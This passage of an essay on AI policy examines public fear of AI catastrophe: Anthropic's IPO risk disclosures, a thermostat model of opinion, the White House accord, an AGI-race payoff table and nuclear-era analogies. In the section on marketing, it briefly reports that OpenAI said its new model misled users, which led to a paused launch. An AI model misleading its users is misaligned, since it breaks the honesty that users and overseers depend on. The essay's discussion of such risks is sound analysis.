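- Its executives' statements about AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts, as Newsbeast reports.

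Anthropic therefore treats both public fear and its own leaders' warnings as threats to its business. But listing a risk doesn't mean that a company expects it to happen. Companies list remote dangers partly because shareholders might sue over one that they left out, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. The list's length is also weak evidence of catastrophic risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's, but 50,400 in the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company.

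SpaceX's filing earlier in 2026 is a more useful comparison, because it also expected much of its future revenue to come from AI. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, SpaceX mentioned a possible backlash over offensive images from its chatbot, Grok, but apparently not opposition to AI itself. Anthropic may take public hostility more seriously, or the hostility may have become harder to ignore in the months between the filings. Anthropic's filing shows that its managers have noticed public opinion, but not that they changed any plan because of it.

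### Are the warnings marketing, or a bid for favourable rules?

Critics still suspect the companies of marketing or regulatory capture, as they did in 2023, and some of the best evidence for this is the companies' own behaviour. Within a fortnight in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). Anthropic emphasises safety to attract business customers, so warnings about AI in general can help it sell its own models.

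The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, identifies a more serious contradiction. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was AI's growing role in building its own successors. Thezvi reads the S-1 as making that same process the core of Anthropic's business plan and claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at it. Amodei could consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone, but readers may fairly discount a company's warnings about a technology it keeps building.

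OpenAI's record gives critics a reason to doubt that its caution will last. In April 2025 it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). That year it also gave safety testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

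The restrictions Amodei wants on chip sales to China would help Anthropic against Chinese competitors whether or not they improved safety. Chinese state media have called Anthropic's warning a response to Chinese competition, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called the laboratories' fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Huang also has a commercial interest, since a slowdown might reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

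Marketing is a poor explanation for the decisions that most hurt a company's business. OpenAI gave up a product launch and told the press that its new model misled users, which was unlikely to help sales. The company says the pause in September came at "a real competitive cost", though nobody outside can check how large it was. Warnings also create legal trouble, such as the suit by Public Citizen.

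According to thezvi, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in its S-1 and tries to sound like a normal company. The S-1 is a good test of the idea that fear attracts money, because it was written to persuade investors. If executives thought that talk of extinction would raise the share price, they would presumably have said more about it.

The evidence that companies seek rules that favour them is more mixed. Lehane wants frontier safety requirements to apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories, not to start-ups. That counts against the idea that OpenAI wants to burden small competitors, although such rules could still discourage a start-up from becoming a serious rival. Amodei's waiting period would hold back whichever company was ahead, and Anthropic's models were among the best when he proposed it. Self-interest probably affects when the companies speak and which rules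 they prefer, but it doesn't explain why they would cancel or delay their own models.

### Insurers, schools and safety funders

Insurers have reason to worry about AI even if the public does not. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms that use the same AI agent, and each firm has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is $100 million. If the losses are independent, the actual total will usually be within about $20 million of that, so the insurer can set a sensible price. If the losses instead come from a single fault that hits every firm at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. The expected total is still $100 million, but one bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

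In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. According to Nolan, Anthropic writes in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Excluding AI protects insurers from very large losses, but it isn't preparation for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

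School districts have acted much faster than legislators, out of concern about learning rather than catastrophe. In September 2026 New York City banned the use of generative AI by elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. A Stanford review published in November found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

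The bans show that ordinary complaints are much easier to respond to than concerns about superintelligence. A school district controls its own classrooms and can lift a ban the following year if the evidence improves. Neither a district nor any single AI company can do the equivalent for superintelligence.

Funders concerned about AI safety are the only organisations here whose plans centre on public opinion. Some of them have moved from persuading elites to paying for videos aimed at ordinary people. They are preparing for catastrophe, but they are trying to create public demand for action rather than responding to existing demand. If concern about extinction keeps growing, their spending may be one cause, and politicians and companies that cite public concern may partly be responding to the funders.

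## How institutions' responses change public opinion in turn

A new law or a company's promise might calm the public, go unnoticed, or convince people that the danger is real. Political scientists have a well-tested model of how government action reduces public demand for more action, but AI policy often doesn't meet the model's conditions.

### The public as a thermostat

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is colder than its setting and turns it off once the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argues that the public treats government policy in much the same way. As an equation:

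R = P* − P

Here P* is how much policy people want, P is how much they have, and R is their demand for more. Pollsters rarely measure P*, because few people have an exact level in mind. They instead measure R by asking whether the government is doing too much or too little.

Suppose AI rules range from 0 (none) to 10 (a total ban), and the public wants 6 but has 2. The gap, R, is then 4. If the government tightens the rules to 4, R falls to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

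Wlezien tested the model on American defence spending from 1977 to 1991. He measured net support for more spending as the percentage of people who thought the country spent too little minus the percentage who thought it spent too much, and looked at how it changed each year. Each 1% real increase in the defence budget lowered net support by 2.7 points. With a flat budget and unchanged feelings about the Soviet Union, net support rose by about 11.5 points a year, so a 10% increase would have cut it by about 15 points (11.5 − 27). Fifteen years of data can't support such precise figures, but the effect remained when he left out the two years with the biggest increases.

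Public opinion can respond to policy even if not every voter follows the budget. If a minority follow the news and everyone else answers polls more or less at random, only the informed people move the average. Political scientist Stuart Soroka says in the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left* that research on how little voters know is partly correct, but that public preferences as a whole often respond sensibly to policy.

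The public responds much less where information is scarce. A 1% increase in social spending lowered net support by only 0.18 points, and people reacted to the total, not to the separate budgets for schools or health. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) found a similar pattern in data up to 2019, with no reliable response on education. Rules for frontier AI are probably even harder to follow than a school budget, since no single number sums them up and many are state laws or voluntary.

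### When action does not calm people

People can react only to the policy they think is in place. The table continues the example, in which the government tightens the rules from 2 to 4.

| How people see the new rules | Policy they want | Policy they think they have | Demand for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| They notice the rules and believe in them | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| They don't notice | 6 | 2 | 4 |
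| They expect companies to ignore most of the rules | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| They take the rules as proof of danger | 9 | 4 | 5 |

Demand can also stay the same for different reasons. If people notice the rules and believe in them, but an incident in the same month raises the level they want from 6 to 8, demand is still 4. A pollster would find no change and might wrongly conclude that the rules had no effect.

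This makes AI polls hard to interpret. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough about AI rose by five points between April 2025 and March 2026, although California and New York passed AI safety laws in that time. Many people had probably never heard of the state laws. Others may have been thinking of the federal government, which favoured light regulation, or may have come to want stricter rules.

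Research on mobile phones offers some evidence that precautions can frighten people. In experiments published in 2005 by Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz, people who were told about precautions against the phones' electromagnetic fields tended to see the fields as more dangerous. No published study seems to test this for AI, but the White House accord could easily have had the same effect, since someone who had never worried about AI might reasonably wonder why six companies needed a safety agreement. On the day of the signing, Dario Amodei told reporters that "the technology has very real risks", the Associated Press reports.

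People may also react to who governs rather than to what the government does. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) argues that this happens on many issues where the parties consistently disagree. Van Hauwaert and colleagues found that net support for social spending was about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents, even after accounting for actual spending. By the same logic, a Republican president who opposes AI regulation should increase public demand for it, even if the rules stay the same.

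YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a change that only partly fits the thermostat model. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. In most thermostat research, the two groups move in the same direction, even if they start at different levels. The growing gap looks more like a response to elite cues. The question also measured worry, and people can worry about AI without wanting more regulation.

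### Why promises from distrusted companies may not reassure

Few Americans trust the people who made the accord's promises. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, 45% answered not at all, 29% "not so much", 21% some, and 3% a lot. In November, Pew Research Center found that 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders, the lowest share for any group it asked about.

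"Tech leaders" includes people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, so the two results do not show that trust rose from 24% to 33% after the accord.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Whether it should depends on how much more likely careful companies are to sign than careless ones. If someone thinks there is a 25% chance that a company is careful, and that all careful companies would sign a voluntary promise but perhaps 90% of careless ones would too, because it commits them to little, then a signature should raise their estimate only to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9), or 27%. If the promise came with inspections and heavy fines, and only 30% of careless companies would accept those, the figure would be 53%.

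The accord has no penalties, and six rivals signed it together, so a signature is weak evidence about any one of them. A law would reassure people in a different way, because it applies to companies whether or not they agree to it, including those that would prefer to be careless.

People who had followed the news closely had another reason for doubt. The newsletter *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the companies spent September calling for binding federal oversight and then signed something weaker. It suggests they may have been seeking regulatory capture, which a distrustful reader cannot easily rule out.

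Most Americans seem to want someone other than the companies to check that AI is safe. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended nine days before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times. Trump praised self-policing at the signing, but CBS News found that people doubted companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves and wanted them to share the job with the government.

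### Opinion before and after the accord

Some polls published after the signing on 29 September can't measure its effect, because the interviews came first. The AP-NORC results came out on 8 October, but *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) dates the interviews to 24–28 September. Quinnipiac published its results the day after the signing, so it must have done most or all of its interviews beforehand.

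The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a pair of polls on Donald Trump's handling of AI. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 67% of adults disapproved in the AP-NORC poll. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* reports that the figure was again 67% in the poll Ipsos ran for ABC News and the *Washington Post* from 9 to 13 October. Most Republicans and most Democrats in that October poll also thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

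So the accord did not visibly improve Trump's rating on AI, but comparing two organisations' polls could easily miss a change of a few points. Other news might also have offset any gain from the accord. The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to *Incumbent Advantage*. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force that weekend, and the midterm campaign was in its last weeks.

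A pollster who was already interviewing people that week could compare answers from 28 September with answers from 30 September. This would remove the effect of slow trends, but not the effect of news about the investigation. Asking the same question in Canada before and after would help to remove the effect of AI incidents, which made news in both countries, but not the effect of the American campaign.

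Random assignment would separate the accord's effect from that of other news much better. A pollster could describe the accord to a random third of respondents, describe a law with the same four requirements plus penalties to another third, and tell the rest nothing. Everyone would then answer the same questions about trust and regulation. The results would show how reading a description of the accord affects people's answers, although most Americans may never have read one. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

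### Belief in AGI and the race between governments

A government that believes AGI is near may try to restrain it or try to build it first. Supporters of racing argue that the first country to have AGI could gain a lasting military and economic lead, so no government should let a rival get there alone. A government that races spends less time on safety, and its rival sees this and hurries too. This increases the danger, and the public may become more worried about a technology its own government is speeding up.

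To see when racing makes sense, suppose there are two countries, and getting AGI first is worth 10 points to a country while coming second is worth nothing.

| What each country does | Chance of catastrophe | Our chance of coming first if there is none | Our expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 5% | 50% | 4.75 |
| Only we race | 15% | 80% | 6.80 |
| Only the rival races | 15% | 20% | 1.70 |
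| Both race | 25% | 50% | 3.75 |

A country's expected gain is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the chance of coming first times 10, the value of winning. Whatever its rival does, racing adds 2.05 points to a country's expected gain and 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Racing is therefore worthwhile for a country that thinks it would lose less than 20.5 points in a catastrophe, or about twice the value of winning. If both countries think this, both race, even though both would be better off if both went slowly. If both think they would lose more than that, neither has a reason to race.

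On these assumptions, belief in AGI encourages a race mainly among leaders who don't also expect AI to cause human extinction, because a leader who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would gain nothing by getting it first. Trump fits this pattern. He calls the extinction warnings a hoax, and in October a White House spokeswoman told reporters that he was determined to keep America ahead in superintelligence, according to iDNES.cz.

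Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build a powerful AI and can gain speed by neglecting safety. In their model, the danger grows with the number of teams and can grow when the teams know more about each other's progress. Claims such as "AGI has arrived" could therefore make a race more dangerous if rival governments believe them.

Critics object that there may not be much of a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could cause one. China's published plan is to spread AI through its economy, not to race to superintelligence, though a government might keep more ambitious plans secret. Others accept that there is a race but think winning it is safer, because a country that is far enough ahead can slow down without losing its lead. Amodei uses a version of this argument to support keeping advanced chips from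 China. The argument works only if the leading country uses its lead for safety.

There is little evidence on how racing affects public worry. Wlezien's results suggest that rivalry can make people want more of an arms race, at least for a while. A 10-point rise in Americans' net dislike of the Soviet Union raised net support for defence spending by about 6.6 points that year and another 6 points the next. Rising budgets then reduced that support. But Americans want their country both to slow AI down and to stay ahead of China, so a government that races may satisfy the demand to stay ahead while increasing the demand to slow down. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't understand why Chinese competition should stop Americans from being "more humane about it".

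### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear arms race shows that a false belief about a rival can drive a government's plans. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union. By late 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 new Minuteman missiles.

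Public fear of nuclear war became a political force in the early 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both adding weapons and Ronald Reagan was rapidly increasing the defence budget. The freeze movement wanted both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side checking that the other had stopped. About a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that had it on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not.

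In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Surveys from before and after the broadcast found little change in people's views on nuclear policy, perhaps because most viewers already feared nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless count the film as a success in changing opinion and policy. It may have affected Reagan more than most viewers. He saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and "left me greatly depressed".

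Reagan adopted a more conciliatory tone towards the Soviet Union in January 1984, an election year, and in 1987 signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The freeze movement and the film probably helped. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and a NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed Soviet officials enough to worry US officials. The treaty also required a willing Soviet leader, and Reagan didn't have one until Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985.

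The freeze movement had faded by then. The thermostat model predicts roughly this once a government starts to do what people want, though movements also run out of energy. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until around 1986. People apparently became calmer before the danger had clearly fallen, and the same could happen with AI if talks or promises reassure the public before anyone makes the systems safer.

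The nuclear freeze campaign shows that fear of extinction can support a practical demand. Its supporters could oppose the arms race without accepting Soviet superiority, because both sides would stop. Support fell sharply when pollsters raised the possibility of Soviet cheating, and a joint slowdown of AI would probably face the same problem. Compliance would also be harder to check, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show what a data centre is training.

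Trippenbach and colleagues point to another difference. Almost everyone in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Nobody has a comparable memory of AI. Nuclear weapons also belonged to governments and had no use in daily life, so a voter could support the freeze without giving anything up at home or at work. AI, by contrast, is built by private companies and used by over a billion people.

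### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, 12 days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. Support for building more reactors fell, and by the early 1980s most Americans opposed it. The federal regulator stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year. It then required better control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, which made plants safer but more expensive.

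American utilities had cancelled dozens of nuclear reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and new orders had almost stopped, so public fear after the accident does not fully explain why construction ended. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973, a rate that doubles demand in ten years, whereas doubling takes 23 years at 3%. Utilities had ordered plants to meet demand that never came, and high interest rates made long construction projects ruinously expensive. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and the accident. Public opposition and stricter rules made a bad investment worse, and it is hard to say how many of those plants would have survived without them.

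The same confusion could arise over data centres. If AI companies earn less than they expect and cancel projects, opponents will be able to take credit for decisions made mostly for financial reasons. But demand for computing power is currently growing quickly, so AI companies have much more reason than the utilities did to keep building despite public opposition.

The nuclear industry's own response is a better precedent for the White House accord. In 1979 it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that this self-regulation worked, partly because each company knew that another's accident could ruin it. AI companies are in a similar position, as Anthropic has told its investors. But the institute had a government regulator behind it that could shut a plant down, and nobody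 has that power under the accord.

Making plants safer did not quickly win back public support. In Gallup's surveys, 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 54% in 2023. An accident abroad can also undo trust built by years of safe operation at home. The share of Swedes who wanted to phase out nuclear power rose from 15% to 36% between 2009 and 2011, the year of the Fukushima disaster in Japan, although Swedish reactors were no more dangerous than before.

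Reactors were also easier to stop than AI would be. Each was a large building that needed a licence to run, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. In most of the United States a company needs no licence to release a model, and once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them.
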